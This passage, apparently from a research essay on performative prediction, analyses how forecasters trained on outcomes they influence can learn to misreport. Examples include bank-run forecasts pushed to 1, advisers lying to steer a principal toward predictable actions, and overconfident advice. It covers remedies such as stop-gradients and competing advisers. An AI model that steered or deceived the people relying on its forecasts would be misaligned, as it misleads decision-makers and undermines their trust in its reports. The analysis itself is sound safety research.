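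Whether training stops at a forecast of p = 0.9 depends on whether the scores are differentiated before or after averaging. If a run happens, the score is 1 − 2(1 − p)², with a slope of 4(1 − p) = 0.4. If no run happens, the score is 1 − 2p², with a slope of −4p = −3.6. Averaging these slopes with the actual chances gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3.6 = 0, so training stops. Averaging the scores before differentiating adds the influence term. The score is 0.98 with a run and −0.62 without one, a difference of 1.6. Raising the forecast raises the chance of a run at a rate of 0.64, which adds 1.6 × 0.64 ≈ 1.02 to the slope. Training on this slope moves the forecast from 0.9 to 1.

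The honest forecast of 0.6 is also stable by definition, but training almost never ends there. The slope of f at 0.6 is 1.225, so a slight rise in the forecast raises the actual chance by more, and the next step moves the forecast further from 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson, whose post on oracles became part of the 2023 paper, proved that small gradient steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the slope of f there is below 1. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.4 and 0.64, so small steps that start near either forecast converge to it.

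Full retraining, which replaces the forecast with the latest observed frequency, also requires a slope above −1 to converge. Suppose a warning leads the central bank to lend the troubled bank money, so that the chance of a run is 0.9 − 2p for a forecast p up to 0.45 and zero beyond. The only forecast that equals the resulting chance of a run is 0.3, and small gradient steps reach it. Retraining that starts at 0.31 instead produces 0.28, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.46, and then alternates between 0 and 0.9 forever.

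Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the sensitivity of the data to the model is less than γ/β, where γ is the loss's minimum curvature and β is the maximum rate at which its gradient can change. For one forecast and squared error, this ratio is 1. They also showed that retraining can fail if any of the conditions on the loss or the data doesn't hold. A cutoff that makes outcomes jump is an extreme case. The bank's response has a slope of up to 1.245, which exceeds 1, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

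### Training that finds the optimum

Policy gradients, the score-function method from reinforcement learning, follow the whole slope, including both the accuracy term and the influence term. If the AI's forecasts vary slightly around a mean of 0.55, the accuracy term is −0.05 and the influence term is +0.25. Starting from 0.55, ordinary training ends at a forecast of 0.1, while policy-gradient training ends at 1.

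However, the peak that a policy gradient reaches depends on where training starts. The score has another peak at a forecast of 0.031, where the actual chance of a bank run is 0.082, and training that starts below about 0.516 ends there. This forecast understates the risk, which makes a bank run less likely.

Q-learning, another reinforcement learning method, avoids this problem by comparing forecasts across the whole range. It tries forecasts at random and keeps a running estimate of each one's average score. With enough trials, the estimates approach the right-hand column of the table above, where a forecast of 1 scores highest. Because Q-learning doesn't use slopes, its estimates would also capture the benefit of crossing the official's cutoff.

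*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* estimates the influence term directly. Its method, performative gradient descent, assumes that the data follow a known type of distribution whose settings depend on the model. It takes a few ordinary gradient steps and estimates the settings after each one. It then divides the changes in the settings by the changes in the model to estimate f′, and uses that to estimate the influence term.

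For the bank, forecasts of 0.90 and 0.92 lead to actual chances of 0.900 and 0.912. Dividing the difference between the actual chances by 0.02 gives an estimated slope of 0.61, close to the true value, and the estimated gradient points towards 1. But to measure that difference of 0.012 with a standard error of 0.003, the newspaper would need about 19,000 observed cases at each forecast. Using forecasts further apart makes the difference easier to detect but the slope estimate less accurate. In the paper's error bound, one term likewise grows as the steps shrink and another grows as they lengthen. The method also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which rules out direct use on a large neural network.

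It worked well on small simulated problems. The final loss was about 9% lower than with ordinary gradient descent for a spam filter whose targets adapted to it, and the loss fell by more than a factor of ten for a regression whose outcomes shifted with the model.

Where f is flat between jumps, the method reduces to ordinary gradient descent. For the official with the 0.6 cutoff, reports of 0.50 and 0.51 lead to the same outcomes, so the estimated f′ is zero. If the reports are 0.59 and 0.61, the estimate is 0.45/0.02 = 22.5, and it would be ten times larger for reports on either side of the cutoff that were ten times closer together. The paper's convergence proof assumes that f has bounded first and second derivatives and that the performative loss is convex, but the official's cutoff violates both assumptions.

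An optimum is also harder to verify than a stable point. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that stability is a property of one model, while optimality requires comparing that model with every other, each on the data it would produce. A newspaper that publishes 0.9 and sees runs in 90% of such cases knows that its forecast is calibrated. To learn that a forecast of 1 scores better, someone has to publish it and see whether a run follows, or already know how depositors respond.

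Researchers disagree about whether the optimum is worth finding. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* treats stable points as a distraction from the real objective, the loss after deployment. That is reasonable for a seller who sets prices to maximize revenue. Oesterheld and colleagues want a forecast that people can use to make decisions, and for them the optimum is a source of error.

### How dishonest the best forecast can be

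At an optimum strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the score is zero. For the quadratic score, rearranging the slope gives

p − f(p) = (p − ½) f′(p)

The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if p is ½ or f is flat at p. Oesterheld and colleagues generalised this to any number of outcomes. If a smooth response f is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family, then with probability 1 no interior optimum is honest, whatever the smooth strictly proper rule.

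This is true even if a change in the forecast changes the chance of a run by a smaller amount, and there is only one honest forecast. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8), where p is the forecast, so the chance moves by a fifth of any change in p. The honest forecast is 0.8, but the best-scoring one is 0.9, which makes the actual chance 0.82.

The same formula implies that if f never has a slope steeper than L, the best forecast under the quadratic score is off by at most L/2. With L = 0.2, that is 10 percentage points. The bound for the logarithmic score is lower, about 4.5 points for the same L. If L is less than 1, there is a single honest forecast, and the best forecast differs from it by at most the error bound divided by 1 − L.

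For two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the actual chance is p, and let g be its slope. The formula then becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

so the rule needs a slope g that is small compared with its own rate of change. An exponential does this: if g(p) = exp(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K.

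Keeping the forecast close to the truth makes the penalty for mistakes very uneven. To guarantee that the bank forecast is within 5 percentage points of the truth, K must be about 25, and the score then penalizes a small misreport 63 times as heavily near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. To guarantee that it is within 1 point, K must be about 125, and the ratio is about a billion. A model trained on such a score would learn almost nothing about forecasts near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, with a ratio that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

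The exponential rule also strongly favors forecasts that make a bank run likely. With K near 125, the best forecast is about 0.913 and the actual chance of a run is 0.908, so the forecast is nearly accurate, but a run is very likely. Reversing the direction of the exponential lowers the best forecast to about 0.095 and the actual chance to 0.098. The designer can choose the direction but has to know in advance which outcome is bad.

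With three or more outcomes, even this remedy is unavailable. For three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. The honest score stays the same along each contour line of the bowl, so a report that is wrong in the direction of a contour loses very little. The proof constructs a world in which shifting the report along a contour moves the actual chances towards higher scores, so the forecaster gains from the shift whatever the scoring rule. The smallest achievable error grows at least in proportion to L. In the proof's construction, this error is only about 1.3% of L when influence is weak, so the theorem rules out a perfect remedy but doesn't show that the errors must be large.

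Oesterheld and colleagues measured how far the best-scoring forecast is from the actual chances in less contrived cases. They simulated random worlds with five outcomes and the quadratic score, where the actual chances were a random linear function of the forecast. They generated 1,000 worlds and dropped 52 in which the computation took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual chances was 0.100, equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the worlds had distances above 0.138. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the honest forecast was 0.152.

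Errors were larger where the honest forecast was far from an even split among the outcomes, and this mattered somewhat more than the strength of the forecast's influence. But in these worlds, each outcome's chance depends entirely on the forecast, and few real forecasts have that much influence.

### Retraining when the model's influence is strong

Recommendation systems may come closer. A video site shows people the videos it expects them to watch, so its predictions affect how much they watch. Moritz Hardt, one of Perdomo's co-authors, studied this situation in July 2026. In Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, the average outcome for an item x is

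α × f*(x) + β × h(x)

where h is the prediction in use and f* is a "stable signal", such as the quality of a video, that does not depend on the model. The earlier convergence theorems require β to be small. Hardt allows it to be any size.

Suppose two videos have qualities of 1 and 2, with α = 1 and β = 3, and the site begins with badly wrong predictions of 5 and 1. Plain retraining gives 16 and 5, then 49 and 17, and continues to grow with the worse video always ahead. Now add a penalty δ times the squared prediction to the loss, a standard technique called regularisation. Each round of retraining then gives

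new prediction = (α × f* + β × old prediction)/(1 + δ)

With δ = 5, the predictions for the two videos start at 5 and 1, then move to 2.67 and 0.83, 1.5 and 0.75, and 0.92 and 0.71. In the fourth round they are 0.63 and 0.69, which puts the better video ahead, and they converge to 0.33 and 0.67. Hardt proved that whenever 1 + δ is greater than the size of β, the predictions converge to a multiple of the stable signal, however weak that signal is compared with the model's own influence.

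When only the ranking matters, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also works, for any positive β. If the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal, the remaining error in direction shrinks by at least about a tenth per round. The same arithmetic applies to a language model repeatedly retrained on a mixture of human text and its own output. In an idealised case with unlimited data, if a tenth of the training text in each round is fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per round.

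These predictions are inaccurate, because when the model predicts 0.33 and 0.67, people watch for 2 and 4 units of time, six times as long. Predictions match outcomes at the stable point of the original loss, but that point is −0.5 and −1, which are impossible watch times and put the videos in the wrong order. Hardt shows how to estimate β from three consecutive models and convert the regularised predictions into the ones at this stable point, but in this example the conversion only gives these useless negative values.

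The result also depends on the form of the response. If the model's influence is stronger for some items than others, retraining can still converge, but the final ranking may differ from the ranking by quality. If the response is a straight line in h, there is at most one stable point unless the items have no signal. The bank has three stable points, so Hardt's theorem does not determine which of them retraining reaches.

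### When people believe that an AI can predict them

The function f describes how people respond to a forecast, which depends partly on how much they trust the forecaster. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether belief in an AI's predictive power changes choices even when nobody knows what it predicted. Its four studies had 1,305 participants and used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

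Each participant saw two boxes and could take both or only box B. Box A held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. An AI had supposedly predicted the participant's choice and put $3 in box B only if it expected them to take that box alone. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Taking only box B makes sense to someone who regards their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

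In the first study, 41% of participants took only box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the box. In the second study, 42% to 45% took only box B with an AI, compared with 15.3% with a random process. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the certain dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI. Giving up the dollar reduced participants' earnings by 10.7% if box B was always full and 42.9% if it was always empty, compared with everyone taking both boxes. The AI made no predictions, and participants received no information about its accuracy.

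Predictions from a human expert also had this effect. In a third study with written scenarios, such as a job interview, 26.7% of participants made the equivalent choice when an AI had predicted their behaviour, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and learned the result each time, while the AI always made the same prediction. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado describe as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. Much of the rise has a simpler explanation. It came from the group whose AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Box B was empty in every round, so those who took only box B earned nothing and had good reason to switch. Even so, 30.6% of this group took only box B in the last round, leaving the dollar behind.

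The experiment does not measure f, because participants never saw a forecast. It is relevant to the bank because the response can change with the forecaster's reputation. If a newspaper's AI settles at 0.9, its forecasts would come true, and readers who know only the newspaper's record would have reason to trust it more. That could make f steeper, giving the next forecast more influence over the bank.

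### Whether a stop-gradient makes a forecaster safer

Treutlein and Hudson argue that if a forecaster can influence the world, it is better for it to have a stop-gradient in front of the outcome. The forecasts then match the model's beliefs, so people have accurate information to act on. Training also doesn't favour one fixed point over another, so the model does not steer events towards whatever scores best.

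The bank example supports the claim about honesty. Depositors and regulators can learn the actual risk from a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9, but not from a forecast of 1. The effect on the bank is less clear. If the starting forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, stop-gradient training ends at 0.1 six times in ten and at 0.9 four times in ten, so the average chance of a run is 0.42. From the same starting points, a policy gradient with little random variation gives about 0.50, and a thorough search for the optimum gives 0.946.

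The comparison reverses if moderate forecasts alarm depositors more easily. In the mirror image of the response, the honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The best-scoring forecast is now 0, which lowers the chance of a run to 0.054. With stop-gradient training, the forecast ends at 0.9 six times in ten, and the average chance of a run is 0.58. The manipulative forecaster is far better for the bank in this case, but only by accident, because its score depends on how predictable the bank is, not on whether the bank survives.

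A real forecaster would start from a number learned from past records, not a random one. If 5% of similar banks in those records had suffered runs, it would start near 0.05 and settle at 0.1. If the records came from a financial crisis, it might start above 0.6 and settle at 0.9, and the new data would then confirm the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that the fixed point reached depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure. They recommend a stop-gradient mainly when the only fixed point is safe, or when a randomly chosen one would probably be safe.

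Dividing the influence among many forecasters also weakens the incentive. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market in which the published forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. A trader's incentive to misreport is proportional to their weight. With the bank's response and the quadratic score, a trader with 1% of the capital would misreport by less than one percentage point. If all the traders are small, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point, but again it may be any of the three fixed points.

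A stop-gradient can also fail. An outer loop that selects among training methods by their total score can favour one that does not use a stop-gradient. A trained model may also pursue something other than what its training rewarded when it faces new questions. And a forecaster that reasons about its readers' reactions may search for a fixed point on its own, and the one it finds may not be harmless. Treutlein and Hudson therefore consider the safest oracles to be those that predict only things they cannot influence, which would exclude a published forecast of a bank run.

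## An adviser to someone who picks the best-looking option

A forecast of a bank run changes the chance of a run because depositors react to it. Asking for a separate forecast for each possible reaction can remove this effect. For example, a regulator could ask how likely a bank is to survive with and without an emergency loan, then decide whether to lend. Each forecast takes the regulator's action as given, so nobody has to find the fixed point that a single public forecast would require.

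Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) explains that an adviser can score better by steering the decision-maker towards an action whose result is easy to predict. This is possible because the forecasts determine which action the decision-maker takes, and only the forecast for that action can be compared with a result.

### A lie that improves the score

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. In their example, a decision-maker, called the principal, wants a project to succeed and can take one of two actions. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. An adviser who knows these chances reports p₁ and p₂, and the principal takes the action with the higher report. The adviser then earns the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened. The expected score is one of these, depending on the action:

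S₁(p₁) = 0.5 log p₁ + 0.5 log(1 − p₁)

S₂(p₂) = 0.25 log p₂ + 0.75 log(1 − p₂)

An honest adviser reports success probabilities of 0.5 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. The principal takes action 1, and the adviser's expected score is −0.693. If the adviser instead reports 0.2 for action 1, the principal takes action 2. The report of 0.25 for action 2 is accurate, and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.562. Nobody tests the false report because the principal doesn't take action 1, and the principal's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%.

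The adviser gains because action 2 is more predictable, not because failure is good for the adviser. If action 1 succeeded 90% of the time, an honest adviser would score −0.325 and would gain nothing by lying.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal always takes the best-looking action, no symmetric scoring rule can reliably lead a single adviser to reveal the best one. A symmetric rule treats all actions and outcomes alike, so it does not reflect which outcomes the principal wants. It also favours predictable outcomes, as in the bank forecast.

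### What gradient training does with the lie

Suppose training starts from the honest reports and adjusts p₁ and p₂ in small steps to raise the expected score. The principal takes action 1, so the slope on p₁ is 0.5/p₁ − 0.5/(1 − p₁), which is zero at p₁ = 0.5. The slope on p₂ is also zero, because a small change in p₂ does not change the choice and nobody scores that report. Training therefore leaves the honest reports in place. To reach the better score, p₁ would have to fall below 0.25, but every step in that direction lowers the expected score until the choice changes.

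Training can still end with the principal taking the wrong action. Training corrects a forecast that starts too high, because the principal tries that action, but the principal may never try an action whose forecast starts too low. Suppose the reports start at 0.1 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2. The principal takes action 2, training lowers p₂ to 0.25, and p₁ stays at 0.1. If both reports start at random numbers between 0 and 1, the principal ends up taking the wrong action in about 22% of runs. The result resembles the lie, but training did not favour it. A mixture-of-experts router can leave a good expert unused in the same way.

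Now let the principal choose less sharply, taking action 1 with probability

w = sigmoid(10(p₁ − p₂))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With honest reports, w is 0.924. The expected score is wS₁ + (1 − w)S₂, and its slope on p₁ is

w × S₁′(p₁) + 10w(1 − w) × (S₁ − S₂)

The part with S₁′ rewards accuracy and is zero at the honest report. The other part is 0.70 × (−0.131), or about −0.092, so training starts to lower p₁. The slope on p₂ is +0.092, so training raises p₂.

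With small steps, the reports settle at about 0.056 for action 1 and 0.351 for action 2. The principal then takes action 2 in 95% of cases. The adviser's expected score rises from −0.683 to −0.630, while the project's chance of success falls from 48% to 26%.

These results depend on how soft the principal's choice is. If the 10 in the formula were 100, the slope at the honest reports would be about −0.0000000002, too small to move the reports in any ordinary training run. But the gain from lying would more than double, from about 0.05 to about 0.13, because the principal would almost always follow the reports.

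### Hudson's simulated principal

Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true chance of each outcome for each action. The principal had randomly generated preferences and chose actions with a softmax, which made those with higher predicted value more likely. Hudson trained a model to forecast the outcomes, and the gradient included the effect of those forecasts on the principal's choice.

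Hudson measured accuracy in two ways: weighted by how likely the principal was to take each action, and averaged equally over all actions. Without any countermeasure, the weighted accuracy rose more than with any other training method. The equal average rose at first, then dropped sharply. The principal's results stopped improving at about the time the two measures diverged.

Hudson explains that the distortion compounds because the worse the forecast for an action, the more the adviser loses if the principal takes it, and the stronger the gradient toward preventing that. In the two-action example, the gain from diverting the principal is 0.131 when p₁ is 0.5 and 0.354 when p₁ is 0.2. The gradient also works against correcting a forecast if the correction would make the principal more likely to choose that action.

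One remedy is a stop-gradient on the choice probabilities. In the example, this removes the part of the slope containing S₁ − S₂, and training moves both reports back to the truth. When Hudson did this to a model that had already learned to steer, the steering decreased and the principal's results improved. Only a developer who controls how the gradient is computed can use this remedy. As with the bank forecast, a model that finds the lie in some other way still gains by telling it.

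### Making two advisers compete

Hudson's main proposal is to score advisers against each other. Two or more advisers forecast the outcome of every action, and each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. With two advisers, this makes the scores zero-sum. For each action, the principal considers only the most favourable forecast, then takes the action whose forecast looks best.

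Suppose adviser B is honest in the Othman–Sandholm example. If A reports 0.2 for action 1, the principal uses B's 0.5 and still takes action 1. A's forecast earns −0.916 and B's earns −0.693, so A's net score is −0.223. If A instead exaggerates action 2 by reporting 0.6, the principal takes action 2 and A's net score is −0.253. If both advisers report 0.2 for action 1, the principal takes action 2 and both net scores are 0. But either adviser can then gain 0.223 by switching to 0.5, which brings the principal back to action 1.

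The theorem describes equilibria, in which no adviser can gain by changing their reports alone. With two advisers, each can guarantee a score of 0 by copying the other. The scores sum to 0, so both must be 0 in any equilibrium. The rest of the proof rules out two kinds of error:

1. Suppose some forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. The principal then takes an action that someone has exaggerated. The other adviser can forecast that action honestly without changing the choice, because only the most favourable forecast counts, and so earns more than 0. This cannot be an equilibrium.
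2. Suppose an adviser understates the best action. The other adviser can forecast it honestly. No other action looks better, so the principal takes it, and the honest adviser again earns more than 0.

So in every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and the forecasts for it are honest. Advisers gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but they also lose nothing if the lies are small. Hudson proved that zero-sum rules of this form are the only symmetric scoring rules that can give this guarantee, and concluded that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

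The principal can handle a large number of actions by splitting them into two halves, asking for forecasts for each half, keeping the better half and repeating. A thousand actions need about ten comparisons.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that all the advisers know the true chances. Suppose B sincerely believes that action 2 succeeds with probability 0.6. The principal takes action 2, and A, who knows the truth, earns 0.253. To prevent the mistake, A would have to report more than 0.6 for action 1 and lose about 0.02. A therefore does better by staying honest and letting the principal make the wrong choice.

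Lying can also be profitable when experts have different information and each is paid for improving on the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that pays experts this way to help it choose between solar and wind energy. The previous forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns 0 because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert earns 2/9. This expert steers the company towards the action where the earlier forecast was most wrong, rather than the most predictable one.

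Hudson's experiments partly address this concern. One version trained the model against an identical copy of itself. Write a₁ and a₂ for one adviser's reports and b₁ and b₂ for the other's. The slope on a₁ is then

w × S₁′(a₁) + (dw/da₁) × ([S₁(a₁) − S₁(b₁)] − [S₂(a₂) − S₂(b₂)])

When the copies are identical, both brackets are zero, so only the accuracy part of the slope remains. The stop-gradient gives the same slope, and the two methods behaved alike in the experiments.

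In the other version, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. Both versions prevented the model from learning to steer, and the principal's results kept improving. When the model had already learned to steer, the version with different forecasts removed the behaviour faster and more fully than the stop-gradient did. Its advantage over the identical copy was not statistically significant.

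Hudson suggests that the more accurate adviser gains when the principal takes a neglected action. In the two-action example, suppose A reports 0.25 for action 1 and B reports 0.15, both too low, and both report 0.25 for action 2. The principal uses A's forecast for action 1. A's advantage over B on that action raises the slope on A's report from 0.67 to 1.15, so training corrects A's forecast faster. In the 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson had instead suggested that the cause was training on a wider range of actions. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

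The results changed little when Hudson used another scoring rule, more than two advisers, or a principal who averaged the forecasts. But all the tests used one small artificial environment, and two forecasts from the same network differ much less than forecasts from two experts with different sources.

### Random choices and shares in the result

Chen and colleagues keep a single score per forecast but require the principal to choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being selected. They divide the adviser's score by the probability of selecting the action taken. The selection probabilities then cancel out of the expected score, which becomes S₁(p₁) + S₂(p₂) however the principal chooses. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to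 be marked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

Suppose the principal takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other action 10%. Honest reports then earn −1.255 on average, more than the −1.479 from reporting 0.2 for action 1. But the principal's chance of success is 47.5% instead of 50%.

The principal can reduce this loss by choosing the worse action less often, but the adviser's scores then vary more. If the probability of choosing that action falls from 10% to 0.1%, the standard deviation of the honest adviser's score rises from 2.1 to 23. In the rare cases where the principal takes action 2 and it succeeds, the adviser's score is about −1,386. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of an observable stand-in for each action's result, so that the score no longer depends on the decision.

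Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know the exact probability of choosing each action. With competing advisers, the principal can choose at random among only the acceptable actions and still give the advisers a strict incentive to forecast the outcomes of those actions honestly.

Another solution is to give the adviser a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an adviser who recommends an action to a principal, who takes it. If the adviser owns shares that pay in proportion to the principal's utility, the adviser earns the most by recommending the best action. Selling the shares at a rising price also reveals how good the adviser expects the result to be, because the adviser buys until the next share costs more than the adviser expects it to pay.

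For a project that either succeeds (y = 1) or fails (y = 0), one such payment is

2py − p²

where p is the reported chance of success. This equals −(y − p)², the usual squared-error score, plus a bonus of y for success. With honest reports, squared error alone gives −0.25 for action 1 and −0.19 for action 2, so it favours the worse action. Adding the bonus changes these to 0.25 and 0.06.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a payment that always encourages a single adviser to recommend the best action can also give it a strict incentive to reveal that action's expected utility, but not much more. It can't elicit the probability of a particular outcome, for example, because any extra reward for forecasting details would make predictable actions more attractive to recommend. Hudson's competing advisers reveal the whole distribution of outcomes for the chosen action, but only if they are assumed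 to have the same knowledge.

Paying by results also requires a measure of the principal's utility, which Hudson considers difficult to specify in general. An action could change what the principal wants or is able to report. The guarantee also depends on the principal following the recommendation. With the softmax principal from the example, the bonus payment has a slope of +0.13 in p₁ at the honest report, so training would teach the model to exaggerate the better action, making the principal choose it more reliably.

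### Steering without a gradient through the choice

Hudson's simulation shows what happens when a developer differentiates through the principal's choice, which few developers would do on purpose. Policy gradients also include the effect of a model's outputs on decisions, as the bank forecast showed. Hudson lists four other ways a model could come to steer decisions.

The model might search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score. If a developer builds in this search, we can calculate what the model will do. An adviser comparing reports of 0.5 and 0.2 for action 1 will choose 0.2 because its expected score is higher. Hudson also considers a model that learns to search during ordinary training, but cites only a general analysis of that risk and no example of a forecaster that learned to do this.

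Selection outside gradient training could also favour models that steer. The most direct experimental support, from Krueger and colleagues, is for population-based training, which copies the best-scoring models in a group. Hudson also mentions economic competition between AI systems, where the support is a theoretical argument.

A model trained only on past data might generalise in an unexpected way once its forecasts affect decisions. The supporting research is about trained systems that pursue the wrong goal in new situations. It makes this possibility plausible but does not show a forecaster learning to manipulate a decision.

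Finally, developers might build powerful models without using gradients. Hudson gives no example, so this route remains hypothetical.

### A person who accepts only confident advice

Human decision-makers can create the same flat regions as the principal in the example. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who sees a recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. The person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs β, and solving the case costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, accepting is worthwhile when the AI's confidence is at least

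c = a − λ/(1 + β)

In the main setting, the person is always right (a = 1), λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the cutoff is 0.75 and solving a case alone is worth 0.5.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the team's expected utility. This was 2h − 1 when the recommendation was accepted, where h is the probability the AI gave to the correct answer, and a constant 0.5 otherwise. Newly initialised classifiers were unsure about most cases, so the gradient was zero and the loss did not change during training. Bansal and colleagues therefore started from a classifier already trained for accuracy, which was confident about enough cases to provide a gradient.

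This starting point helps, but it does not remove the cutoff. Suppose the AI has 70% confidence in a type of recommendation that is correct 90% of the time. If its confidence rose to 100%, the person would accept and the average value would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but the slope at 70% is zero. Suppose instead that the AI has 80% confidence in a type that is correct 70% of the time. The average value is 0.24, and training raises the confidence towards 100%, where the value is 0.4. Lowering the confidence below 75% would be better, because the person would then solve these cases themselves, for a value of 0.5.

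Bansal and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier on two artificial and four real datasets, including ones on credit risk and hospital deaths. Expected utility improved in 10 of the 12 combinations, usually with some loss of accuracy. Empirical utility, which counts actual correct and incorrect decisions, improved in only three combinations, all with artificial data, and fell in all eight with real data. For the linear model of hospital deaths, expected utility rose by 0.066 while empirical utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

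The mismatch came partly from the objective, not only from flat regions. Bansal and colleagues reduced the datasets to two variables and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier, which doesn't require gradients, and the mismatch persisted. The formula 2h − 1 rewards higher confidence even when the evidence doesn't justify it, whereas the actual result depends only on whether the person accepts the answer and whether it is right.

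On the FICO credit data, the classifier learned to give low-confidence predictions for every case. Its expected utility rose to 0.5, exactly what the person would achieve without it. This result is useful for deciding when not to use an AI adviser, but it is not an improvement in teamwork. The experiments involved no human participants.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) later used data on how people respond to advice. Participants answered questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers, which they did about half the time. Two small neural networks were trained on this data to predict whether a person would revise their answer and by how much. Because these networks are smooth, gradients could pass through the predicted human response to adjust the confidence shown with the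 advice.

The training made the advice overconfident. It kept the recommended answer but raised the advice's minimum confidence, because people tended to ignore hesitant advice. In new trials with 50 US participants per task, the overconfident advice improved accuracy and confidence in the correct answer more than the original did on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants on two tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the altered advice can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

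As with the softmax principal, training with a gradient through the decision led the adviser to misreport. Here the objective was a correct final decision, so the misreport helped the person. It helped partly because the advice was more accurate than the participants were. On the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% of the time.

A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that accepting more of an AI's advice can raise or lower a person's accuracy, depending on which of them is right more often. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person accepts half of the advice that contradicts their own answer, whether or not it is correct, their final accuracy is 80%. If more confident wording raises acceptance to 80%, accuracy rises to 86%. If the person is instead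 right 90% of the time and the AI 70%, the same change in acceptance lowers accuracy from 80% to 74%.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) also replaces the fixed cutoff with an estimated probability that people will accept advice that contradicts their own judgement, given how confident the person and the AI each are. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) adds the effect of advice on trust. In its model, people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the rate at which it agrees with them in the cases where they are confident.

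Suppose that in the unsure cases a person would be wrong 40% of the time and the AI 10%. If the AI agrees with the person in 80% of the confident cases, the error rate in the unsure cases is 16%. If it always agrees, the rate falls to 10%. The AI's advice in the confident cases doesn't directly change any decision, so the objective rewards agreement even when the person is wrong.

Amin and colleagues proved that a single model generally cannot be best at both agreeing with people when they are confident and being accurate when they are unsure, so they train one model for each purpose and switch between them. On a benchmark built from recorded human accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard AI, and by 6% compared with a single model trained for team performance. The gain depends on the assumed link between agreement and trust, and it comes from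 an adviser that agrees with people when they are confident but wrong.

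## A news recommender selected by an outer training loop

Hudson's most direct evidence that selection can favour steering comes from experiments by Krueger and colleagues. They study auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a news site might score its recommender on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The score rises if the recommender learns what readers like, but also if readers with unusual tastes leave or the remaining readers' interests narrow. Such shifts are not always harmful, since a good collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing crashes.

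### A gain that arrives one step later

In the first test, a model with no inputs predicts two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so the intended prediction is 0 for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A model that always predicts 0 and 0 has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A model that always predicts 0 and slightly more than 0.5 has an expected squared error of about 1.25, because its error on the second number is about 0.25 higher but it makes no error on the first.

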